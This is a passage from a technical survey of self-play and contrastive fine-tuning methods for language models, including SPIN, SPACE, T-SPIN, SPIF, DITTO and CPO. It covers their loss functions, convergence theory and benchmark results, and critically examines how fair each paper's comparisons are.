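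Summing over all texts is infeasible, so Guo and colleagues estimate the sum from the model's own samples, weighting each by the inverse of its probability under the base model. They keep a running average of the estimate for every prompt, and results were much worse without it. DFT2, a version that needs less computation, leaves out the weights and uses log-probability per token. The model can reduce DFT2's loss without limit by making its own samples less likely.

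Guo and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral-7B on the preferred answers from UltraFeedback, which various models had written. They drew the model's own samples after instructing it to be unhelpful. The other methods used the same samples.

| Method | IFEval | GSM8K | Average of 7 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 49.72 | 45.26 | 61.79 |
| SPIN | 23.11 | 46.02 | 57.80 |
| SimPO | 18.85 | 2.58 | 51.40 |
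| SimPO with SFT term | 43.62 | 42.53 | 60.13 |
| DFT | 51.20 | 48.22 | 62.84 |
| DFT2 | 51.20 | 45.49 | 62.56 |

SPIN's four-point deficit comes almost entirely from IFEval. On the other six benchmarks, SPIN averages 63.6 and SFT averages 63.8. The unhelpful samples may have hurt SPIN, because its theory assumes samples from the frozen model under the ordinary prompt. Even so, the result weakens the case for skipping SFT, which NVIDIA's run of SPIN on the same base model had seemed to support.

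DFT beat SFT by about one point on the same reference answers, and it nearly equalled SFT followed by DPO on the full preference pairs, which scored 62.98. The gain from the contrast is much smaller than those reported in the SPIN and SPACE papers, which lack such a matched comparison, but it is a single result without error estimates. Trained on a mathematics dataset, DFT reached 79.15 per cent on GSM8K, against 77.7 per cent for a published SFT model trained on the same data. On UltraFeedback, using two of the model's own samples per training step was better than using one, but using four was worse, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

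### The same loss for images

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had applied SPACE's loss with k = 1 to image generators earlier that year, in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*. Real training images are the references, and the frozen generator supplies the noise. They expected this to improve on maximum likelihood because no real model is flexible enough to match the data. Maximum likelihood severely penalises a model that gives any training image a very low probability, so a limited model spreads its probability too widely and produces blurred or odd images. The contrastive loss penalises those images directly. The argument applies to a model with plenty of data but too little capacity, a case that large-sample theory doesn't cover.

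The unmodified loss failed to scale because log-probabilities of images can reach magnitudes in the thousands, where the sigmoid is flat and its gradient is almost zero. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiplied the scores by a factor β, typically 0.01 to 0.1, and gave the model's own samples a separate weight α, typically 0.5 to 50. Long text answers can cause the same saturation, and SPACE has no β to reduce it.

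With β below 1, the binary form's optimum normally requires scores that no probability distribution can have. Zheng and colleagues prove that a suitable weight α also fixes this by making the optimum a proper distribution, the same one that SPIN's formula gives. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, an α of about 1.23 gives (0.787, 0.197, 0.016), which overshoots the references exactly as SPIN does. A language model would need a different α for every prompt, because the right value depends on how far the model is from the references on that prompt.

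Image quality improved substantially, as measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). FID fell from 1.85 to 1.30 for a diffusion model that generates 32-by-32 images, and from 1.96 to 1.26 for one that generates 512-by-512 images. The tested model most similar to a language model was VAR, which generates an image as a series of tokens. The FID of its larger version fell from 4.74 to 1.79 in two rounds of training. Part of that drop only replaces the effect of common sampling tricks, which already gave the model an FID of 2.17 before this training.

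Zheng and colleagues also continued maximum-likelihood training on one of the diffusion models, and it brought no improvement. This is a cleaner control than most of those for language models, because maximum-likelihood training had clearly stopped helping on the same data that the contrastive loss then used. The contrastive loss helped across a wide range of α and β.

The experiment makes the gain look larger than a fair test of the loss would. In each round, Zheng and colleagues kept the best model over all settings and checkpoints, presumably judged by FID itself, and the diffusion models went through dozens of rounds. They also used a small β, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes real images from generated ones. They compare this to guidance, a standard technique that sharpens images during sampling but reduces their variety. Exaggeration helps when the typical flaw is blur, but in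 text, reference answers may differ from generated ones in accuracy or merely in style.

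## T-SPIN and SPIF: two other remedies for unstable self-play

SPACE changes SPIN's loss so that later rounds don't undo the gains of earlier ones. T-SPIN, a second remedy that largely the same team presented at the same conference, adds a third answer to each pair and removes the frozen model from the score. SPIF, from researchers at the University of North Carolina and Microsoft, keeps the frozen model but gives every score a finite target.

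### A third answer from the initial model

Before the first round of T-SPIN (Triplet-based Self-Play Fine-Tuning), the initial model answers every prompt once, and the trainer keeps these answers for all later rounds. Each training example then has a reference answer y, an own sample y′ from the latest model and the initial model's answer y₀. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, use the loss

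−log σ(β[log p(y) − log p(y′)]) − w · log σ(β[log p(y′) − log p(y₀)]),

where p is the trained model's probability and w is the weight of the second term. (The paper writes α for β, and β for w.) They set β to 1. In the first round, when y′ and y₀ come from the same model, w is zero, and afterwards it is 0.1.

The first term makes the reference answer more likely than the latest sample, and the second makes the latest sample more likely than the initial answer. Wang and colleagues repeat the degeneration argument from the SPACE paper. They reason that even if the first contrast fades, the second remains because the initial answers are still worse than the latest ones.

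However, the second term adds no information about the references. It treats the latest answers as better than the initial ones, so if a round has made the model worse at something, the term reinforces the decline. It probably helps mainly by stopping old mistakes from returning, as SPIN's mixture of samples from two rounds may also do. In the paper's sample answers, the initial model responds to a request for a thank-you card with ten questions about the organisation. The questions disappear after the first round of training, some return after the second, and from the third round on the model writes only the letter.

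### Removing the frozen model

SPIN's game penalises the opponent for moving away from its frozen previous version. T-SPIN replaces this penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The frozen version then no longer appears in the solution, and an answer's score is β times its log-probability.

Wang and colleagues made this change because, in SPIN's second and third rounds, they saw reference answers with higher log-ratio scores but lower log-probabilities than the model's own samples. In the second round, this was true of nearly half the training pairs. A model generates text according to probability, so a higher score did not make it more likely to write the reference answer. With T-SPIN, the reference answers had the higher average log-probability in all three rounds the researchers tracked.

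The figure of nearly half is close to what we would see if the model matched the references perfectly. Both answers in a pair would then come from the same distribution, so the reference would be the less likely one about half the time. In the three-answer example, a matched model should give C a sixth of the probability of A, even when C is the reference and A is the model's own sample. The averages are better evidence of a problem, because they would be equal in a matched model. But these are sums over tokens, so they also depend on which answers are longer.

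Removing the frozen model also changes the optimum of training. Suppose the model has already reached the reference distribution, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), from an initial (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). With β = 1 and w = 0.1, T-SPIN's expected loss is lowest at about (0.37, 0.35, 0.28), so further training would make the three answers almost equally likely. S-SimPO, which also ignores the frozen model, has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues derive the opponent's best reply and the gradient of the loss, but they do not prove that the reference distribution is the optimum.

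Real training stays far from that optimum, because long answers hardly ever repeat. The more practical difference is how the losses weight pairs. SPIN gives every pair the same weight at the start of each round. In T-SPIN, the weight is almost 1 if the reference answer's log-probability is 10 below that of the model's own sample, and almost zero if it is 10 above. Training therefore concentrates on references to which the model assigns low probability, including many that are unlikely just because they are long.

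Wang and colleagues also tested a version with three answers and a frozen model. It did worse than T-SPIN in every round.

### T-SPIN's results

The experiments use the Zephyr SFT model and the base version of Mistral-7B, with 50,000 of the ChatGPT-written answers in UltraChat200k as references. The table shows averages over ten benchmarks, which overlap only partly with the ten in the SPACE paper.

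| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr SFT, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Zephyr SFT, T-SPIN with w = 0 | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| Zephyr SFT, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Mistral-7B, T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |
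| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |

T-SPIN improved in every round on both models. On Zephyr, GSM8K and the instruction-following test IFEval account for nearly nine tenths of the total gain. The third answer seems to matter most in the second round, where it adds 3.1 points, almost all from the same two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report that results in that round changed little as w varied between 0.1 and 1. It would be odd for a weight of 0.1 to matter this much and a tenfold increase to change almost nothing, so some of the 3.1 points may be chance. All the results appear to come from single runs.

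The T-SPIN paper makes a better-matched comparison with imitation than the SPIN paper does, because it includes SFT on the same number of reference answers. Zephyr averaged 42.56 per cent after two rounds of T-SPIN with 50,000 references. After two passes of SFT, it averaged 40.65 per cent with 50,000 references and 42.01 per cent with the full 200,000. Contrasting the references with the model's own outputs therefore added about two points at equal data, and made up for using a quarter as many references.

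T-SPIN's lead over SFT on the full dataset comes entirely from IFEval, where it scored 26.98 to SFT's 19.31. On the other nine benchmarks, SFT averaged slightly higher, at 44.5 to 44.3. On Mistral-7B, T-SPIN needed four rounds to pass the 44.17 that SFT reached on the full dataset.

SFT also did far better in the T-SPIN experiment, where it raised the Zephyr model's GSM8K score from 25.85 to 42.25, than in the original SPIN experiment, where another epoch slightly lowered that score. Formatting is the most likely cause, as it is for the model's low starting scores in the SPACE paper. Wang and colleagues put every prompt into a plain template with the headings "Instruction" and "Response", which differs from the chat format in Zephyr's earlier training. Some of the gains from T-SPIN and SPIN on this model may therefore come from adapting to the template, which SFT can also teach.

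### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, explain SPIN with a theory from robotics. Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert without any measure of success. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, does what SFT does. Adversarial imitation learning instead sets up a game between two players. The reward player assigns each answer a reward, trying to give the expert's answers a high average reward and the model's answers a low one. The policy player changes the model to raise the average reward of its answers. The game ends when no permitted reward gives the expert's answers a higher average than the model's.

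The reward player maximises

average reward of reference answers − average reward of own samples − penalty on the reward.

A link function, such as SPIN's logistic one, can also transform the difference between the averages nonlinearly. Li and colleagues show that the game minimises a distance between the references and the model, and that the link and penalty determine which distance.

| Method | Link | Limit on the reward | Distance minimised |
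|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, linear version | none | a cap, which can be arbitrarily high | total variation |
| SPIN, logistic version | logistic | a cap, which can be arbitrarily high | KL divergence |
| SPIF | none | penalty on squared rewards | mixed χ² divergence |

In the linear version, the best reward function assigns the highest permitted value to every answer that is more common in the references than in the model's output, and the lowest to every answer that is less common. The resulting gap is twice the cap times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the three-answer example, this distance is 0.3. SPIN sets no cap, so the gap can grow without limit.

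For the logistic version, Li and colleagues start from Chen and colleagues' formula for the ideal result of a round. They prove that each round multiplies the KL divergence between the references and the model by at most 1 − 1/β. With β = 5, the divergence in the example falls from 0.277 to 0.168 in one round. SFT minimises the same divergence directly. The proof requires β to be at least 1, so it doesn't cover β = 0.1, which Chen and colleagues used for three of their four rounds.

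The logistic loss doesn't limit the reward either. With β = 1, the ideal reward is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's reference probability to its probability under the model. If writers give an answer one time in ten and the model gives it one time in a million, the reward is 11.5. It grows without limit as the answer becomes rarer in the model's output. Li and colleagues worry most about prompts where the reference is no better than the model's own answer, since an unbounded reward can overfit such pairs.

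### The χ² penalty in SPIF

SPIF (Self-Play Imitation Finetuning) bounds the reward by penalising its square, averaged equally over reference answers and the model's own samples. The game then minimises a χ² divergence, a distance based on squared differences in probability, between the references and an even mixture of references and model answers. The best reward for an answer is

(1/c) × (reference(y) − current(y)) / (reference(y) + current(y)),

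where c is the strength of the penalty. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the reward lies between −1/c and 1/c. With Li and colleagues' setting of c = 2, the rewards for A, B and C in the example are 0.167, 0 and −0.3. An answer that the model practically never gives gets at most 0.5.

Using β · s as the reward turns this into a squared-error loss. For one pair, it is

½(β · s(y) − 1/c)² + ½(β · s(y′) + 1/c)² + (ζ/4)(s(y)² + s(y′)²).

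The first two terms pull the reference answer's reward towards 1/c and that of the model's own sample towards −1/c. Like NCA, the loss pushes the reference answer's reward back down if it rises above its target. It also pushes the sample's reward back up if it falls below −1/c. The last term, with weight ζ, discourages any change from the frozen model.

The published settings make it unclear which part of the loss bounds the reward. Li and colleagues list β = 0.001 and ζ = 0.001. At this β, a reward of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 500, which a 256-token answer could reach only if each token became about seven times as likely. If the listed values enter the loss as written, the ζ term stops a reference answer's score at about 1, where its reward is only 0.001, so the theoretical limit of 0.5 has almost no effect.

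Without the ζ term, the loss would push each answer almost equally hard at any score the model is likely to reach, much like the linear version of SPIN. When Li and colleagues removed the term on the smaller of their two Qwen models, the average over four benchmarks dropped only from 66.7 to 66.0, still above SPACE's 65.7. The bounded reward therefore probably doesn't explain most of SPIF's advantage.

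### What the convergence theorem covers

Li and colleagues measure progress by the duality gap, the total amount that the two players could still gain by changing their strategies. After T rounds, they prove that it is at most a constant times

(D + B) · R² / √T.

R is the largest permitted reward, D is the largest KL divergence between the references and any permitted model, and B is a similar limit on how far apart two rewards can be. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

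The theorem applies only to the linear link, so it excludes the usual logistic SPIN. It assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the references exactly, that the best reward is also within reach, and that each player solves its step exactly. It covers the average of the models from all rounds, not the last model, which is the one a trainer keeps. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that the references and the best reward may be out of reach in practice.

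They argue that SPIF benefits because its R is 1/c, while SPIN's can be arbitrarily large. But a looser upper bound does not mean slower convergence, so this shows only that the theorem guarantees little about SPIN. After three rounds, the length of their main experiments, 1/√T is still 0.58, so the guarantee is of little use there.

### SPIF's results

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and an instruction-following version of Mistral-7B. They used 50,000 examples from UltraChat and five random seeds. The table gives the average score on ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande after three rounds, and reports GSM8K separately.

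| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.24 | 63.16 | 72.91 | 84.91 | 33.36 |
| SFT | 64.88 | 64.30 | 73.29 | 85.67 | 36.94 |
| SPIN | 64.78 | 64.47 | 73.35 | 86.31 | 39.13 |
| SPACE | 65.70 | 64.81 | 73.62 | 87.24 | 39.52 |
| SPIF | 66.67 | 65.53 | 74.02 | 88.55 | 40.44 |

SPIF comes first in every column, but the rows for SFT and SPIN may be the most informative. After three rounds, SPIN's four-benchmark average was within 0.2 points of SFT's on all three models, and SPIN had a visible lead only on GSM8K. SPACE was ahead of SPIN everywhere, by 0.3 to 0.9 points on the averages. That is independent support for the SPACE paper's ranking, but the lead is much smaller than the nearly four points in that paper's Mistral-7B experiment.

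SPIN's average also rose from round to round on two of the models and held steady on the third, so the decline that motivated SPACE and T-SPIN did not appear within three rounds. The instability Li and colleagues report is in the gradient, which shrank from near 10,000 to about 0.0001 under SPIN but stayed roughly between 10 and 100 under SPIF. A shrinking gradient is normal for a loss that stops training on pairs it has already separated, and it did not hurt SPIN's benchmark results. In a longer run of SPIF on Qwen3-4B, scores levelled off after the third of six rounds, which Li and colleagues attribute to the ceiling that any imitation method has.

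### Bounding the ratio itself

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*. Their method, RDRO, uses ordinary preference data, in which people or models have labelled single answers as good or bad. An earlier method estimates how much more often an answer occurs among the bad answers than among the good ones, a ratio that can become infinite if an answer occurs in only one group. RDRO instead compares the good answers with a mixture of both groups, α parts good to 1 − α parts bad. Since the mixture contains the good answers, the new ratio cannot exceed 1/α.

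They assume that the frozen model is this mixture. The loss starts out as the binary form of NCE with the frozen model as noise, which is SPACE's loss with k = 1. Splitting the noise into its good and bad parts gives, for a good answer y and a bad answer y′,

(1 + α) · log(1 + e^s(y)) − s(y) + (1 − α) · log(1 + e^s(y′)).

At α = 0.5, this is exactly NCA's pairwise loss with β = 1, including its finite target for the good answer.

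Takahashi and colleagues prove that the model converges to the distribution of good answers as the data grow, provided the model is flexible enough and the mixture assumption holds. The assumption fails when reference answers are paired with the model's own samples. The frozen model then generates only the rejected answers, so it can equal the mixture only if it already matches the references. The limit on the ratio still works, but convergence is no longer guaranteed, which is why the pairwise NCA loss stopped about halfway to the references in the three-answer example.

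Takahashi and colleagues also object that SPIN shares DPO's loss and so can't represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This limitation matters for human judgements but not for SPIN's pairs, whose labels record only where each answer came from. The odds that A rather than B is the reference follow from each answer's probability under the reference distribution and under the model, so they can't form a cycle.

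Their experiments test RDRO only on labelled preference data, with three seeds per model. On a set with one labelled answer per prompt, Llama-3-8B won 17.3 per cent of length-corrected AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after RDRO, against 15.7 after the earlier ratio method. On a second set, RDRO used α = 0.5, so comparing it with DPO also tests NCA's loss against DPO. RDRO did better on the two Llama models (12.7 against 10.1, and 17.1 against 16.0), and DPO on the two Qwen models (7.1 against 5.3, and 12.4 against 8.8).

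### Training only where the answers differ

DRIFT (Difference-aware Reinforcement through Iterative Fine-Tuning), presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, masks the word sequences that the reference answer and the model's own sample share, so that the contrastive loss covers only the rest. A second loss rewards the right words wherever they appear in the answer.

Masking spares the correct words that the rejected answer shares with the reference, so it suits tasks where the two answers overlap heavily. DRIFT's developers tested it on summarisation with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They report that it outperformed SFT and SPIN, with improvements of up to 16 per cent on SAMSum, a dataset of summarised chat conversations.

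In open conversation, two good answers may share little beyond common words, and the method would treat a harmless synonym as an error. Masking also breaks the link with NCE, because the score of a partly masked answer is no longer the log-ratio of the whole answer's probabilities and changes with the answer it is paired with. DRIFT's developers prove convergence only in the sense that training settles when the masked distributions agree.

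### Whether the comparisons are fair

No one has compared all these methods in one experiment. Wang and colleagues, most of whom also worked on SPACE, tested T-SPIN against SPIN and SFT but not against SPACE. Li and colleagues included SPACE in their comparison but not T-SPIN, although they cite it. RDRO was tested on a different kind of data, and DRIFT on a different task.

SPACE and T-SPIN can be compared indirectly because both experiments started from Mistral-7B with identical scores on GSM8K (37.68) and IFEval (23.63). After five rounds, SPACE had reached 46.02 on GSM8K and 35.90 on IFEval. T-SPIN had reached 45.92 and about 36.9, the latter calculated from its average score. The two remedies have very different theories but are practically tied on these two benchmarks, which account for much of each method's gain.

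SPIN's results also differ between the same two papers. Both report training Mistral-7B with SPIN on 50,000 examples from UltraChat200k, but the GSM8K score after the second round was 32.85 in the SPACE paper and 39.67 in the T-SPIN paper. This gap of nearly seven points is larger than many of the gaps between methods. Neither paper states the β used for SPIN, so the settings may have differed.

The SPIN baseline in the T-SPIN paper also used only the newest samples in each round. T-SPIN had the initial model's answers as well, so a fair test would have given SPIN some older samples too, as the original SPIN experiment did. Li and colleagues trained SPIN and SPIF on samples from the latest two rounds, but they don't mention doing so for SPACE. In the first round, before any mixing, SPIF led SPACE by 1.1 points on Qwen3-4B, 0.2 on Qwen3-14B and less than 0.1 on Mistral-7B. By the third round,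 SPIF's lead on Mistral-7B had grown to 0.7 points, which the extra samples could explain as easily as the χ² penalty.

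## Human writing as the preferred side: personal style and translation

In most experiments on SPIN and competing methods, ChatGPT wrote the reference answers. When people write them, the label "preferred" can mean two things. If a model should learn to write like a particular person, that person's text is the target by definition, so knowing who wrote a text is enough to label it. If the model should produce good translations or summaries, human text is only a proxy for quality, and the model's version may be better, so someone still has to compare the two.

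### DITTO: one writer's style from a handful of texts

In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach a model one person's writing style from fewer than ten samples. For a participant in their user study, GPT-4 drafted an email to a friend that praised the film *Inception* in the style of a review. The participant discarded the draft and wrote a rambling message about having watched *Tenet* three times without understanding it. Only the second email sounds like the participant, though neither is better in general.

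Their method, DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), begins with SFT on the writer's texts, which the trainer stops early to avoid memorisation. The resulting model serves as the frozen model until the end. The current model then generates ten own samples for each text, trains for ten steps, generates ten more samples, and so on for 40 steps. DITTO puts everything written so far into one order:

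writer's texts > latest samples > earlier samples > first samples.

A training pair can come from any two levels, and the text from the higher level is preferred. In each batch, 70 per cent of the pairs compare the writer's text with one of the latest samples, 20 per cent compare it with an older sample, and 10 per cent compare a later sample with an earlier one. The loss is DPO with β = 0.05.

The older samples keep the model from reverting to earlier behavior, much as SPIN's mixture of two rounds does. The pairs that contrast two of the model's own samples address overfitting. If only the writer's few texts ever appear on the preferred side, training lowers the probability of everything else the model writes, which can cause overfitting. Using these pairs assumes that each version of the model is closer to the writer than the one before. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees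 this, though they usually saw it happen. T-SPIN's second loss term relies on the same assumption.

The DITTO paper also claims to prove that the method can outperform the writer. Its lemma states that the model's average reward exceeds that of the writer's texts if a certain inequality holds between the best achievable objective and two KL divergences. But by another result in the same appendix, this inequality is equivalent to the conclusion, so the lemma gives no independent reason to expect the model to outperform the writer. The paper also defines the writer as someone whose texts earn the highest possible average reward, so a model could beat seven particular texts but not the writer's average. This definition makes sense for personal style, because nobody can write more like a person than that person does.

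### The benchmark on twenty authors

Shaikh and colleagues took ten authors from a collection of students' emails and blog posts and ten from a collection of news articles. For each author, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on seven of that person's texts. They then gave GPT-4 a new text by the author and two generated texts, and had it pick the generated text more similar to the author's. The table gives each method's average win rate as a percentage. "Few-shot" means that the prompt contained all seven training texts.

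| Method | Student writing | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 31.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 63.9 | 53.7 |
| Mistral, plain prompt | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| Mistral, few-shot | 46.9 | 40.4 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 |

DITTO beat SFT by 15 points on the student writing and by 9 on the news articles. The SFT baseline trained on the same texts for longer than DITTO's own SFT stage did, so it is a reasonable test of plain imitation. DITTO's lead was statistically significant against every method except few-shot GPT-4 on the student writing.

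On the student writing, DITTO was much more reliable than SFT, with win rates ranging from 58 to 82 per cent across authors, compared with 18 to 86 for SFT. Two authors for whom SFT worked very badly account for more than half of the gap between the methods' averages, while SFT was ahead for one author. With so few references, much of the benefit of the contrast seems to come from avoiding failures of imitation.

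Shaikh and colleagues also tested the judge, GPT-4, by asking it to pick the right author's text over another student's on the same topic. It chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of the time when the alternative was its own output from a plain prompt. The judge is therefore better at spotting machine text than at telling two human writers apart, so DITTO may have won some comparisons only because it sounds less like a language model. This weakens the comparison with prompting more than the one with SFT, because the SFT model learned from the same human texts.

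### New samples, but an old frozen model

SPIN's experiments left open whether later rounds help because they bring new samples or because they reset the frozen model. Shaikh and colleagues tested the two separately on the student writing:

| Version of DITTO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1 |
| No pairs of two own samples | 68.1 |
| No older samples against the writer's texts | 63.6 |
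| All own samples generated at the start | 57.3 |
| Frozen model replaced at each iteration | 45.8 |

New samples helped a great deal, and replacing the frozen model, as SPIN does, hurt more than any other change. Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which fits how the loss works, since each replacement restores full weight to texts the model has already seen many times. This may do little harm with 50,000 references, but with seven, keeping the frozen model fixed is an important limit on how far the model fits them. The lack of that limit may explain why SPIN did worse than SFT here.

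Increasing the number of the model's own samples per text from two to ten also improved the win rate by 21 per cent in relative terms and made results more consistent across authors. Using more than ten brought little further improvement, and running more than six iterations made the model worse.

Training with DITTO took 15 minutes for seven texts, compared with two minutes for SFT, and the model lost some of its general abilities. When asked for a program, it sometimes answered that it had no idea how to write code. DITTO stores what it learns in a small set of added weights, which a user can switch off for such requests. Doing so fully restored the lost abilities.

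### Writers judge the results

In the user study, 16 people, many of them doctoral students, each chose four email-writing tasks. For two of the tasks they wrote two emails each, starting from a GPT-4 draft if they liked. On average they changed a little under half of the draft. They then compared emails generated by five methods for the other two tasks, without knowing which method had produced each one.

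DITTO won 68.8 per cent of its comparisons and SFT won 55.5 per cent. GPT-4 won 51.6 per cent with the participant's emails in the prompt, 46.9 per cent with a prompt the participant had written and revised, and 27.3 per cent with a plain prompt. Each figure rests on only 32 emails, but DITTO's lead over every other method was significant. This is better evidence than the benchmark because the judges were the people whose style the model had to learn. Notably, a 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 after training on four emails.

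To compare DITTO with ordinary preference labels, one member of the research team also wrote four emails and then labelled 500 pairs of the model's own answers. DPO on pairs from the original model performed far worse than DITTO. Even when the pairs came from a model that had first gone through SFT on the four emails, 500 were not enough to match DITTO. One person's labels are weak evidence, but the result makes sense because choosing between two generic-sounding answers gives the model little information about how the person writes.

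### Translations that score higher than the reference

In translation, by contrast, the human reference is not the better answer by default. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, wanted to improve ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model that had already gone through SFT on human translations. They first checked whether those translations were worth imitating, using FLORES-200, a standard dataset with about 2,000 sentences in each language. They scored the references, ALMA's translations and GPT-4's with two large neural networks, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, which take the source and a translation as input and predict how people would rate the translation, without comparing it to a reference.

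The table averages the scores over German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. The brackets give the share of sentences on which the model scored higher than the reference.

| Direction and metric | Reference | ALMA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, KIWI-XXL | 85.3 | 88.3 (73%) | 89.2 (79%) |
| Into English, XCOMET | 88.8 | 92.7 (60%) | 94.7 (54%) |
| From English, KIWI-XXL | 87.9 | 85.6 (42%) | 87.3 (49%) |
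| From English, XCOMET | 94.4 | 93.1 (35%) | 94.2 (38%) |

The models won clearly only when translating into English. The way FLORES was built helps explain this. Professionals translated English sentences into the other languages, so the English "reference" is the original sentence, and the metrics measured how well it matched a translation of itself.

The paper's own example of a bad reference is probably accurate. The English reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", and Xu and colleagues fault it for leaving out the full name of the CEP, Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. The Chinese text says that Martelly had been selected for the council for the fifth time, and both models translated it that way. But Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, so the English most likely means that this was the fifth council of his presidency. If so, the Chinese translator made the mistake and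 the models repeated it.

In the direction where the references are human translations, they scored higher on average than either model, but the models did better on 35 to 49 per cent of sentences. A rule that always prefers the reference would therefore often choose the translation with the lower score. On the test sets from WMT, the field's annual translation competition, GPT-4 outscored the references by about 0.4 points when translating from English and by 2.5 to 3.6 points when translating into English.

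### Choosing the better side sentence by sentence

Xu and colleagues therefore used the metrics to choose the preference pairs. For each sentence, they scored the reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's translation by averaging the two metrics. They used the highest-scoring translation as the preferred side and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected side, and discarded the third. ALMA's own sample can thus be preferred over the human reference, which never happens in SPIN.

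Their loss, Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), is

−log σ(β[log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)]) − log p(preferred).

The first part is DPO without a frozen model, which saves memory and computing time. The second is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred translation, and it counteracts likelihood displacement.

Xu and colleagues justify dropping the frozen model with a theorem that the first part of the CPO loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss with an ideal frozen model. Their proof assumes that this ideal model gives the preferred translation a probability of one. It would then give the rejected translation a probability of zero, which makes the constant infinite, so the case for CPO has to rest on its experimental results.

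They trained ALMA on about 22,000 pairs and tested it on WMT data. The table gives average scores for the same five languages.

| System | Into English: KIWI-XXL | XCOMET | From English: KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 80.10 | 85.77 | 83.47 | 92.85 |
| Competition winners | 81.19 | 87.13 | 84.81 | 93.78 |
| GPT-4 | 82.60 | 89.41 | 83.83 | 93.23 |
| ALMA | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
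| ALMA with SFT on preferred side | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| ALMA with DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| ALMA with CPO | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

The benefit of adding contrast to imitation depended on the translation direction. Into English, SFT on the preferred translations alone achieved 53 per cent of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL and 70 per cent on XCOMET. From English, SFT slightly lowered both scores, while CPO raised them by 3.1 and 1.3 points. DPO on the same pairs did not help in either direction until Xu and colleagues added the SFT term.

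The quality of the rejected translations also mattered. In another run, Xu and colleagues made them by deleting and swapping words in the preferred translations. For translation from English, this cut the gain on KIWI-XXL from 3.1 points to 0.5 and nearly eliminated the gain on XCOMET. A model that already translates well learns little from avoiding scrambled sentences, which agrees with Gutmann and Hyvärinen's advice to use noise that resembles the data.

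### The same metrics as selector and judge

KIWI-XXL and XCOMET were used both to choose the preference pairs and to evaluate the results, so CPO may have trained ALMA to score well on these metrics instead of to translate well. A learned metric has biases and blind spots, and training on its choices can reinforce them. *InPars+* (2025), which applies CPO to generating synthetic search data, nevertheless treats such a metric as objective.

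Xu and colleagues reply that when only one of the two metrics chose the pairs, scores on the other rose by almost as much, but this is weak evidence because the two metrics belong to the same family. BLEURT, a metric from outside that family, rose by about one point in each translation direction, which is more reassuring. BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with the reference, fell from 31.9 to 27.0 for translation from English. Xu and colleagues consider BLEU outdated for strong systems. A drop is also natural when a model stops imitating references, but it means the verdict on CPO depends on which metric one trusts.

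They also argue that if the gains came from metric bias, SFT and DPO on the same pairs would have produced similar gains. This doesn't follow, because CPO may be better at learning whatever the pairs contain, including the metrics' biases.

The human evaluation is the most direct evidence that CPO improved ALMA's translations, at least from Chinese into English. Four bilingual raters each scored 100 pairs of translations on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had written which. ALMA averaged 4.86 before CPO and 5.16 after it. The model trained with CPO wrote the better translation in 37.5 per cent of cases and the earlier model in 22.2 per cent, with ties in the rest.

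The raters did not score the human references, so only the metrics support the claim that models beat them. They also did not score the model trained with SFT on the preferred translations, which achieved between 44 and 59 per cent of CPO's gain on the two metrics for Chinese into English. The human evaluation therefore can't separate the effect of contrasting translations from the effect of imitating better ones.

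### When people prefer the model's summaries

Human raters have directly compared reference summaries with model outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. The raters judged how well each summary conveyed the post to someone who could not read it.

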